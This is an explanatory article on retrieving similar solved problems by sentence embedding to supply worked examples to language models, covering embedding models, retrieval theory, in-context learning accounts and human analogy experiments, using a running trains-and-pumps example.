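# Retrieving similar solved problems by sentence embedding to guide language models

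## How solved problems are retrieved and shown to a model

Retrieving similar solved problems is a technique for helping a large language model solve a new problem. Such a model is a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. For each new problem, a search component finds the most similar problems in a store of solved ones and adds them, with their solutions, to the model's input. The model then writes its own solution. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

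Most versions of the technique search by sentence embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. Comparing two lists takes little computation, so a computer can search millions of stored problems in a fraction of a second. Users of the technique hope that a problem that reads like the new one can be solved with the same idea, and that the model will then apply that idea. However, the search may return a problem that reads like the new one but needs a different method, and the model may not apply the idea even when given exactly the right problem.

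### Worked solutions in the prompt

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing, and an in-context example is a solved problem placed in the prompt before the new one. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a survey by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), gives the usual format as k questions, each followed by its answer, and then the new question with the answer left blank for the model to fill in. An attempt with no examples is called zero-shot.

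An answer alone shows little about how to reach it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore puts written reasoning between each example question and its answer. The model then tends to write similar reasoning before its own answer. Luo and colleagues report that this markedly improves performance, especially in models above a certain size. For hard problems, the examples need to be worked solutions, meaning stored problems together with their reasoning steps, because the steps show the method.

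Early users of in-context examples wrote a handful by hand, or drew them at random from training data, and used the same ones for every question. That suits a narrow task, but when questions vary widely, most of a fixed set will be irrelevant to any given question. A retriever, the component that ranks stored problems, therefore selects new examples for each question. The formal goal is to select the examples that make the correct answer most probable when the solver, the language model attempting the problem, continues the prompt. That probability can't be computed for a new problem because the correct answer isn't known yet, so retrievers use similarity instead. Most of the studies in the survey measured similarity of language. Few tried similarity of structure, often because the structure of an unsolved question is difficult to extract.

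### Trains and pumps

A small example shows how the substitution can go wrong. Suppose the new problem, the query, asks when two trains will meet if they start 300 km apart and approach each other at 60 and 90 km/h. The gap closes at 60 + 90 = 150 km/h, so they meet after 300 / 150 = 2 hours.

The store holds two candidates. In candidate A, the average-speed problem, a train covers 300 km at 60 km/h and returns at 90 km/h, and the question is its average speed over the whole trip. The outbound trip takes 5 hours and the return takes 3 hours 20 minutes, so the train covers 600 km in 8⅓ hours and averages 72 km/h. In candidate B, the pump problem, two pumps fill a 300-litre tank at 60 and 90 litres a minute. Together they deliver 150 litres a minute, so they fill the tank in 2 minutes.

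The average-speed problem has surface similarity to the query, with the same trains, units and numbers in nearly the same words. A solver that imitated its solution would divide a total distance by a total time, or might divide 300 by 72 and wrongly conclude that the trains meet after a little over four hours. The pump problem shares the query's method, which is to add two rates that act at once and divide the total by their sum, so a solver that imitated its solution would answer the query correctly.

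The answer to the pump problem is also 2, so a solver could copy the number and appear to have transferred the method. A 450-litre tank, which takes 3 minutes, would remove the ambiguity.

### From store to answer

Before any query arrives, the pipeline's builder collects problems with worked solutions, runs each problem's text through an embedding model and saves the vector with the text. Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, did this for 500 optimization problems (finding the best plan under given constraints) that a language model had written. Roy paired each description's vector with a Python script that solves the problem, so a search over descriptions returns code.

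When a query comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the retriever compares that vector with every stored one. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors q and d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths in the denominator gives a value that depends only on their directions. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

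The vectors below are invented for illustration. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and no single coordinate has a clear meaning. Here the first coordinate represents the story (positive for trains, negative for liquids), the second represents the quantities, which all three problems share, and the third represents the method (positive where two rates act at once).

| Problem | Invented vector | Cosine with the query |
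|---|---|---|
| Query: two trains approach | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| A: average speed, out and back | (2, 2, −1) | (4 + 4 − 1) / (3 × 3) = 0.78 |
| B: two pumps fill a tank | (−2, 2, 1) | (−4 + 4 + 1) / (3 × 3) = 0.11 |

Each candidate differs from the query in a single coordinate. The average-speed problem scores higher because these vectors give the story twice the weight of the method. If the weights are exchanged, the query becomes (1, 2, 2), the average-speed problem (1, 2, −2) and the pump problem (−1, 2, 2), and the two cosines are swapped. The ranking therefore depends on which coordinates the embedding model's training has made large, since the cosine formula itself does not favour wording over method.

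The retriever ranks the stored problems by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the new problem's embedding, then keeps the top k. With k = 1, the prompt contains the average-speed problem and its solution, followed by the new problem about two approaching trains, and the solver generates an answer.

Ding, Cen and Wei (2023), in *Using Large Language Model to Solve and Explain Physics Word Problems*, built a simple version of this pipeline. They gathered 1,008 junior-high-school physics problems, embedded them with Sentence-BERT and recorded each problem's three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. To save computation, they compared problems only within the same topic, such as kinematics or heat, so the search could not retrieve a pump problem for a train problem, regardless of the embeddings.

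### Ranking by shared words

Retrieval does not need embeddings. Lexical retrieval ranks texts by the words they have in common with the query, and its standard formula, BM25, dates from long before neural language models. For each query word w that occurs in a stored text, BM25 adds

IDF(w) × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b L / M))

where f is the number of times w occurs in the text, L is the text's length and M the average length in the store. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few texts contain, so "pump" counts for more than "the". The constants k₁ and b set how quickly repetition stops adding to the score and how strongly the formula penalizes long texts.

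On the trains query, BM25 also ranks the average-speed problem first, because "train", "km" and "km/h" match and "litre" does not. Its ranking differs from an embedding's when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. If the query had used "locomotive" instead of "train", BM25 would have lost a match that a good embedding keeps. Luo and colleagues list two weaknesses of BM25, that it does not recognize synonyms and that it cannot be fine-tuned for a particular task. They also cite several studies in which examples chosen by BM25 improved the solver's results, and BM25 remains a standard baseline.

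### Sentence-BERT

Much of the early work used the embedding model Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built to reduce the computation needed to compare sentences. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was then the best tool for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it had to process both together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes one run of the network per pair, or 49,995,000 runs, which would take about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. Matching one new question against the 40 million on Quora would take more than 50 hours.

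One remedy is to run each sentence through BERT once, save a vector and compare the vectors later. BERT produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so practitioners either averaged these or took the one for CLS, a special token at the start of the input. Reimers and Gurevych found that both methods work badly. They used seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and measured how well ranking the pairs by the cosine of their vectors matched ranking them by human rating, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81 and CLS vectors 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.32.

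BERT's vectors do contain the relevant information. The same authors fed them to a classifier that could learn a separate weight for each coordinate. On tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, averaged BERT vectors scored 84.94 and GloVe vectors 81.52. Cosine similarity, by contrast, treats every coordinate alike, and BERT's original training, which was largely filling in masked words, did not require the angle between two sentence vectors to mean anything.

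Sentence-BERT adds that requirement by training BERT further. Two copies of BERT with shared weights each process one sentence of a pair. Mean pooling then averages each copy's token vectors into a single vector, u for one sentence and v for the other. Reimers and Gurevych tried three training objectives, and the choice among them depends on the training data.

Their main one is classification. The data were about a million sentence pairs from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, in which people had marked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier receives u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v|, and predicts the label:

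softmax(W (u, v, |u − v|))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts both the matrix W and BERT to make the right label more probable. After training, users discard W and keep only the encoder. The difference term is essential. Without it, agreement with human ratings on a development set fell from 80.78 to 66.04, presumably because the term ties the label to the distance between the two vectors.

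The regression objective needs pairs with a numerical similarity rating, and trains the cosine of u and v to match the rating. The triplet objective uses an anchor text a, a positive p that should lie near it and a negative n that should lie further off, and minimizes

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

which reaches zero once the positive is closer than the negative by a margin of 1. With the approaching trains as anchor, the pump problem as positive and the average-speed problem as negative, this loss would teach exactly the ranking that a solver needs. Reimers and Gurevych took their triplets from Wikipedia, where the positive was a sentence from the same section of an article as the anchor, a matter of topic. None of the data behind Sentence-BERT marks two problems as having the same method, and later developers had to train retrievers on reasoning data to supply that signal.

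Training took less than 20 minutes. The average on the seven datasets rose to 74.89, and the search that had taken 65 hours now took about 5 seconds to embed the sentences and a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines. But Sentence-BERT was less accurate on a standard similarity benchmark, where the best BERT that processed both sentences together scored 88.77 and the corresponding Sentence-BERT scored 86.10.

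Sentence-BERT fell further behind BERT in an experiment on arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims and gave similar reasons. With all three topics in the training data, Sentence-BERT nearly matched BERT, scoring 74.13 against 74.84. When the models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, Sentence-BERT fell to 50.65 and BERT to 57.23. BERT can compare two arguments word by word, but Sentence-BERT has to encode each one separately, even on a topic it was never trained on. Retrieving problems by method also requires recognizing similar reasoning across unfamiliar subjects, which was hard for a single vector to capture in 2019.

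### The embedding models of 2026

Later embedding models still turn each text into one vector and compare vectors by cosine, as Sentence-BERT does, but most of the rest of the design has changed. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, instead of from BERT. In these models each token's vector draws only on the tokens before it, so the method appends an end marker to the text and uses the marker's vector, which draws on the whole text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Google's Gemini, lets every token draw on the whole text, and keeps mean pooling. It maps text, images, audio and video to vectors of 3,072 numbers in one shared space. The first 768 and the first 1,536 numbers are also trained to work alone, so a user with a large collection can save space by storing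 only the shorter vectors.

Both groups trained with a contrastive loss, which for a query q and a matching text d⁺ has the general form

−log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ)) ]

The sum runs over non-matching texts d⁻. These are the matches of other queries in the same training batch and often some hard negatives, which resemble the query but aren't relevant to it. The loss falls as the match's score rises relative to theirs, and the temperature τ controls how much extra weight the highest-scoring non-matching texts get.

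Zhang and colleagues leave a negative out of the sum if its cosine exceeds that of the marked match by more than 0.1. This is sensible for ordinary search, where a text that scores so well is probably a relevant one that nobody labelled, but it can backfire when matching problems by method. Suppose the pump problem is the marked match for the trains query, with an invented cosine of 0.11, and the average-speed problem has an invented cosine of 0.78. Ranking the average-speed problem first is the error that most needs correcting, but training would never correct it because the rule would drop that problem from the loss.

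The training data have changed as well. Zhang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write about 150 million text pairs, varying the task, language, length and difficulty, and then reused about 12 million of the better ones in a second stage. Their models accept up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT, which is enough for a long worked solution. They also accept an instruction added only to the query, so a user can ask for problems with the same solution method without embedding the stored texts again, though the models may not follow the instruction.

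By December 2026 there were many embedding models to choose from. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) lists Google, Amazon and ByteDance among the companies that sell access to leading multimodal embedding models, and Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia among those that publish the weights. OpenEmbed itself is published with its training data and code as well as its weights. Nvidia's newest family of models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026), has versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and led the retrieval leaderboard RTEB at the end of November.

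Larger embedding models do not always retrieve plain text better. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) compares a 311-million-parameter text model, which stores one vector per passage, with a 748-million-parameter model that stores several to compare passages in finer detail. The smaller model ranked results better on English retrieval tasks (0.526 against 0.509, where 1 is a perfect ordering) and trailed by 0.004 on multilingual tasks. Other work reduces the computation that large models need. The largest encoder in *Giga-Embeddings* (Minkin, 2026) has 10 billion parameters but uses only about 1.8 billion for each token, and it processes text 25 percent faster than a conventional 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

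Joint comparison, which Sentence-BERT was built to avoid, is now used as a second stage. A reranker takes the short list that the embeddings produce and processes the query together with each candidate. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a language model receives both texts and an instruction, and the score comes from how likely the model is to produce "yes" relative to "no" as its next word. It is practical to run a large model on 20 or 50 candidates, but not on the whole store. A reranker can only reorder the short list, so if the pump problem is at rank 400 and the list ends at 50, the reranker can't recover it.

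### Choices the builder has to make

The choice of which text to embed affects the method most directly. Roy embeds only the problem description, while Luo and colleagues describe systems that embed the whole example, including the solution. In the trains case, the solutions are more alike than the problem statements, since both contain 60 + 90 = 150 and 300 / 150 = 2. But the query has no solution, so it is an uneven match for an example that includes one. Some systems have the solver draft a solution and search with that.

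The survey finds that more examples generally help, but each additional one helps less. Ding and colleagues saw a small reversal with GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026. It answered 73.2 percent of sub-questions correctly with one retrieved problem and 71.9 percent with three. Accuracy fell in kinematics (from 75.9 to 70.0 percent) and electricity (from 85.8 to 71.7 percent), while it held steady or rose in the other topics. Ding and colleagues suspect that in a long prompt GPT-3.5 mixed up the conditions of the examples with those of the problem to be solved.

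Their headline result is 73.2 percent with examples against 49.3 percent zero-shot, but some of that gain would probably have come from asking again. They supplied examples only after a zero-shot attempt had failed, so the higher figure counts problems solved on either attempt. They report no second attempt without an example, although they noticed that GPT-3.5's answers changed from run to run.

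Scoring each problem separately and taking the top k also tends to produce k examples of the same idea. For a query about trains, a store with a hundred train problems will return only train problems at any reasonable k. One remedy in the survey sorts the store into k clusters and takes the nearest problem from each, so a cluster of tank-filling problems would also supply an example. Another picks one example, adds it to the query and searches again for something that complements it.

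The order of the examples can greatly affect how well a model performs. Luo and colleagues cite work by Lu and others in which rearranging the same examples moved a model from near-random results to the best then known, and work by Zhao and others in which models favoured answers near the end of the prompt. A prompt ending with the average-speed problem might therefore push a model toward that problem's answer, 72. Order seems to matter less when the examples are retrieved.

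Duplicates make it harder to measure how well the technique works, though they matter less to someone who only wants answers. When a stored problem restates the query and has the same answer, the solver can copy it. Ding and colleagues found a few identical texts under different entries in their collection and changed the numbers or paraphrased them. This stops the solver from copying a final answer, but it still sees the same problem with different figures, which is much easier than applying a method across different situations, such as trains and pumps. They also tested 175 problems from other websites, where one retrieved example raised accuracy from 52.6 to 63.0 percent, less than half the gain on the original collection.

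A filter can also discard examples that are not similar enough. Roy states the pipeline's underlying assumption, that similar descriptions imply similar mathematical structure, and adds a gate for cases where it fails. The gate accepts a retrieved problem if its cosine similarity is 0.88 or more and rejects it if the similarity is below 0.70. In between, a language model decides whether the retrieved problem's structure would be useful.

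Accuracy on three sets of optimization problems rose from 40 to 72 percent, 40 to 56 percent and 32 to 56 percent when the model used retrieval with the gate. Each set had only 25 queries, so the largest gain was eight problems. The scoring allowed an error of 5 for answers without retrieval but only 0.001 for answers with it. This difference works against retrieval, so it cannot explain the improvement. Roy did not test the gate separately or try other thresholds.

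This kind of gate protects against a misleading example but does not find a better one. With the invented vectors, it would reject the pump problem, which scores 0.11, without examining it. It would send the average-speed problem, which scores 0.78, to the language model to judge. The model's best choice would be to reject that problem too, leaving the solver to attempt the train problem zero-shot.

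## What theory says about embeddings and in-context examples

A retrieved example helps only if the retriever finds a problem with the right method and the solver then uses that method. A simple formula keeps the two conditions apart. Let p be the chance that the retrieved example shares the new problem's method, g the gain in accuracy when it does, and h the loss when it does not, both in percentage points relative to zero-shot. The average effect of retrieval is

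p·g − (1 − p)·h

Suppose 30 percent of retrieved examples use the same method as the new problem, and each of those raises the solver's accuracy by 10 points, while each of the others lowers it by 3. The average effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 points, or four to five extra correct answers on a test of 500 problems. A researcher could easily mistake that for noise and conclude that examples have no effect, even though those with the right method raise accuracy by 10 points.

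A retriever that is right 90 percent of the time would also give an average gain of 0.9 points if a good example added only 1 point and a bad one did no harm. But better retrieval would help much more in the original case, where doubling p to 0.6 would raise the average effect to 4.8 points, than in this one, where even a perfect retriever would raise it only to 1. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure p separately or choose the examples themselves.

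The formula is a simplification, since two problems can share part of a method and a prompt often holds several examples. An unrelated example may also help by showing the format of a good solution, which would make h negative. The gain measured with hand-picked examples may exceed the g of a working system, because a retriever may find same-method examples mainly for routine problems that the solver would have solved anyway.

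### How many sets one vector can reach

Better training can raise p, but perhaps only up to a limit, because an embedding model represents each problem as one vector of fixed length. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the vector's length restricts which sets of documents a search can return.

In their setting, a store holds n documents and each query should return a particular set of k. All vectors have d coordinates and length 1. A query succeeds if every document in its set outscores every other document by at least 2γ, where the margin γ protects the ranking against noise and rounding. If some query succeeds for every possible set of k documents, then

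d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof compares volumes. If two queries return different sets, some document must score above another by the full margin for one query and below it by the full margin for the other, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Each possible set needs its own query vector, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets.

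With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, an embedding needs at least 4 dimensions to be able to retrieve every one of the 4,950 pairs among 100 documents. For a million documents, it needs at least 52 dimensions for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred. Current models commonly use 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, so the bound does not rule out retrieving three or ten examples for a solver.

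The bound is a minimum, and in practice vectors need more dimensions. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, until they gave the right rankings. Covering all pairs among 100 documents then took about 18 dimensions instead of the minimum of 4. By extrapolation, 1,024 dimensions would cover all pairs among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 would cover 250 million.

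Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the best achievable margin when retrieving sets of k items from a store of n. The required dimension therefore grows only slowly as the store grows. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, found that in a large store the gap in scores cannot exceed about 1/√k in any dimension. For sets of a hundred, that limit is 0.1. The figure of 425 assumed a gap of 0.2, which no number of dimensions would achieve for sets of that size.

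### Why embedding models fail on LIMIT

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 profiles, each listing fewer than 50 things that a person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair.

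Single-vector models struggled to reach 20 percent recall, the share of correct documents found, even when they could return 100 profiles. When the store held only the 46 profiles and each model returned two, the best single-vector model stayed below 60 percent, while BM25 reached 97.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 profiles in one prompt. Replacing the items in the profiles with synonyms cut BM25's score by nearly 90 percent and a Qwen3 embedding model's score by 38.9 percent.

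The number of dimensions cannot explain these failures. Freely adjusted vectors solved the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 5 dimensions are enough in principle if no margin is required. They attribute the failures to unfamiliar text, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated items, and to a mismatch between what cosine similarity measures and what the queries are meant to find.

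The two groups disagree about whether training helps. Weller and colleagues trained a model on data similar to LIMIT, got no more than 2.8 percent recall among the top ten results, and concluded that unfamiliar text did not cause the low recall. S and colleagues raised the same measure from about 1 to about 40 percent, but their retrained models lost more than 40 percent of their recall on ordinary web search. The groups' results may differ partly because Weller and colleagues kept the test items out of their training data, whereas S and colleagues split LIMIT itself at random.

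S and colleagues also found that adding a million irrelevant web passages to SciFact, a scientific collection, reduced recall among the top ten results by roughly 20 percent. Adding unrelated problems to a store of solved ones may likewise lower p.

Models that keep a vector for every token do much better on LIMIT than single-vector models. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs cases in which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to match per-token vectors.

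### Room for the answer, but no way to learn it

LIMIT is artificial, and a store of solved problems may behave differently. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined more realistic collections, including three of mathematics and programming problems from BRIGHT. In this benchmark, the right documents are those that help to answer the question. They kept the stored vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. They compared the recall of these vectors with that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, before and after training the model on some of the questions.

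| Collection | Ceiling | Before training | After, on training questions | After, on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.994 | 0.310 |
| TheoremQA (questions applying theorems) | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.998 | 0.213 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 1.000 | 0.062 | 1.000 | 0.116 |

The model learned the training questions almost perfectly but generalized poorly to new ones. It had only 77 to 135 training questions per collection, and Wikum and colleagues note that a different training set-up might do better. The ceiling of 1 does not show that the stored vectors contain information about method, because with 2,560 dimensions and an average of two to five relevant documents, some vector will rank almost any small set first.

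Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can exist but be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from certain hidden groups, so changing one word can change the whole set of right documents. A small network can represent the perfect encoder, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to beat chance. Standard gradient training has this limitation under some conditions. A learner that can use individual training cases solves the task quickly.

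A small change in wording can also change the method needed to solve a problem, for example when a train returns instead of meeting another train. But nobody has shown that real problems have the odd-or-even structure that makes the artificial task hard.

### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

Cosine similarity may reflect accidents of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot product of the two predicts the user's choices. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by four and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by four changes the cosines between items but leaves all the dot products, and therefore the predictions, the same.

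For example, multiplying the third coordinate (the method) of the invented vectors by 4 gives (2, 2, 4) for the trains query, (2, 2, −4) for the average-speed problem and (−2, 2, 4) for the pump problem. The average-speed problem's cosine with the query falls from 0.78 to −0.33, and the pump problem's rises from 0.11 to 0.67. This reverses their ranking, although training only on dot products would not favor either scale.

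Whether training fixes the scale depends on how it penalizes large numbers. One common penalty leaves the scale open, and Steck and colleagues found that one of the equally good solutions gives any two different items a cosine of zero. Another penalty fixes the scale, though not necessarily at a useful value. Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports related evidence from text that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements.

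The argument applies more to some text embeddings than to others. Sentence-BERT's main training objective leaves the scale of each coordinate similarly arbitrary, because the classifier's matrix W can cancel any change of scale, and users discard W after training. Newer contrastive losses use the cosine itself, which is one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest. The cosine then reflects whatever counted as a match in the training pairs, which for most training data is not a shared solution method.

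### Copying from the example

The values of g and h depend on how the solver uses an example. Researchers have proposed several accounts of this, which differ most over examples that have the same method as the query but a different answer. The pump problem with a 450-litre tank is such an example for the trains query, because its answer is 3 and the query's answer is 2.

One account is that language models learn from in-context examples by copying. In these models, each token draws on earlier tokens through components called attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If the text contains "A B", for example, a later "A" makes "B" more likely to come next. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports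 experiments that disabled this matching and copying in widely used models. It concludes that the heads are essential for learning from a few examples and that they also match patterns that are only approximately alike.

A solver that copied the pump solution literally would answer the trains query with 3, so this example would do harm. Approximate copying could help. The pump solution adds 60 and 90 and then divides 450 by the sum, and a solver that has just added the trains' speeds might do the same division with 300 in place of 450. The gain would depend on how closely the steps of the two solutions match, so copying offers little when two hard problems share an idea but carry it out in different steps.

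### Recognizing a task the model already knows

Another account is that examples help the model select which of its existing abilities to use. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, this barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

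Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that experiments with in-context examples can mix together. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in training. Task learning is picking up a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples. In tests on three families of models, recognition alone gave reasonable results but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and improved with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse learning from examples.

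If a solver just recognizes methods it already knows, the 450-litre pump problem helps only when the solver can combine rates but would not have thought to do so here. Errors in the worked solution should then matter little, as long as the method remains recognizable. If task learning also occurs, a sufficiently capable solver could learn a new method from the example, and errors in the steps would be harmful.

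### Averaging over similar examples

A more mathematical account treats the solver as taking a weighted average. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proved that ideal statistical inference from a prompt approaches the following formula as the number of examples grows:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new question, xᵢ and yᵢ are the question and answer of example i, and K measures how similar two questions are. Han and colleagues also found that attention and internal features in language models behave in ways that match the formula.

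With a single example, K cancels and the formula predicts that example's answer, however dissimilar the question. Applied to final answers, it predicts 3 for the trains query, whose correct answer is 2, when the prompt holds only the 450-litre pump problem. Adding the average-speed problem raises the prediction to about 63 when the weights are the earlier cosines, 0.78 for the average-speed problem and 0.11 for the pump problem. Swapping the weights still gives about 12.

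The formula makes more sense for classification, where averaging labels gives a probability for each. It could also apply to a worked solution if y stood for the next step instead of the final answer. A pump problem with a high weight would then make "add the two rates" a more likely step, but the solver would still have to put in the right numbers. The weights also depend on the solver's internal measure of similarity, which may differ from the retriever's cosine similarity. If the pump problem is included in the prompt, the solver might therefore give it more weight than the retriever does.

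Under all of these accounts, a near-duplicate with the same answer can help. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) varied the similarity of the example and found a gain only for near-duplicates.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems do not deal with mathematical methods. Weller and colleagues treat relevance as an arbitrary table of which documents answer which queries, and the difficulty depends on how many different sets of documents the table contains. If every problem used exactly one of 500 methods, a retriever would need to return only 500 different sets, but the number grows quickly if problems combine methods freely. Nobody has established whether problems in a large, hard collection mostly use single methods or combine them freely, and Weller and colleagues say that they cannot predict which kinds of combination will fail.

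The theorem by Weller and colleagues also uses a stricter standard than a solver needs, because the retriever must return every document in the right set ahead of all others. They leave open what happens when some mistakes are acceptable. A solver may need only one useful example among several, and any of a hundred problems with the same method might do.

The theory of in-context learning has a similar gap. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses linear regression as its test case. Each prompt contains number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next value. The rule's coefficients change from prompt to prompt, but fitting a line is always the right method, so the model never has to choose between methods or adapt one to an unfamiliar problem.

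## Experiments on people given analogous problems

Psychologists were studying how people choose and adapt a method decades before language models could solve problems. They call the solved problem the source and the new one the target, and they call the two analogous if the same relations hold among their parts, even if their subjects differ. The pump problem is analogous to the trains query, for example. The distinction between surface similarity and shared method comes from this work, in which researchers also found that a person can know a suitable source and still not think of it.

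### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested students on a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to use rays to destroy an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only there. In one experiment, 4 of 50 students found it without help.

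The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive at once.

In the fourth experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones in what they thought was a study of recall, and then attempted the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92 percent) found the solution. They did not tell the other 15 this, and 3 of the 15 (20 percent) found it. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories.

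The two groups recalled on average 32 and 34 of the story's 43 statements, so poor memory does not explain the gap. Students without the hint had to notice that the story was relevant and then apply it, and the hint removed the first step. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) interpret solution rates before and after a hint in the same way.

The fifth experiment measured both rates in the same people. Thirty-seven students read the military story without the irrelevant ones. Sixteen (43 percent) found the solution before any hint, and 28 (76 percent) had found it by the end. If those 28 are the students who could apply the story, 57 percent of them did so unprompted, and 0.57 × 0.76 ≈ 0.43. The 0.57 is slightly too high, because about one student in ten finds the solution without any story. It corresponds to p, a machine's chance of retrieving an example with the right method, while the 0.76 depends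 on what the solver does with the example.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) puts the typical solution rates at about 10 percent with no story, 30 percent with the story, and 75 percent with the story and a hint. It also mentions a flaw in the analogy, since the general protects the soldiers while the doctor protects the tissue around the tumour. Keane dealt with this flaw in a replication and got much the same results. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also replicated the advantage of a hint.

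The hint may do more than point to the story. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people who memorize a story's wording store it in too much detail, and that a hint prompts them to think of it in more general terms. Students also had only three stories to consider, so they could have tried each in turn, which nobody could do with everything they remember.

Even when all students were told to use the story, success depended on how closely it matched the problem. After the attack story, 76 percent produced at least part of the solution. Only 49 percent did so after a version in which the general solved a different problem, organizing a parade, in a similar way.

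The attack story also narrowed the students' search. Without it, 28 percent proposed shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of those given the story. This narrowing is harmless when the source has the right method, but it can mislead when the method is wrong. In another experiment, students first devised their own plans for the general. Of those who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 42 percent went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, which would not spare the tissue. Among the other students, 14 percent suggested this.

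### What brings an old story to mind

Gentner and colleagues studied why people overlook good analogies. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones, each matching one of the originals in a particular way, and wrote down any original that came to mind.

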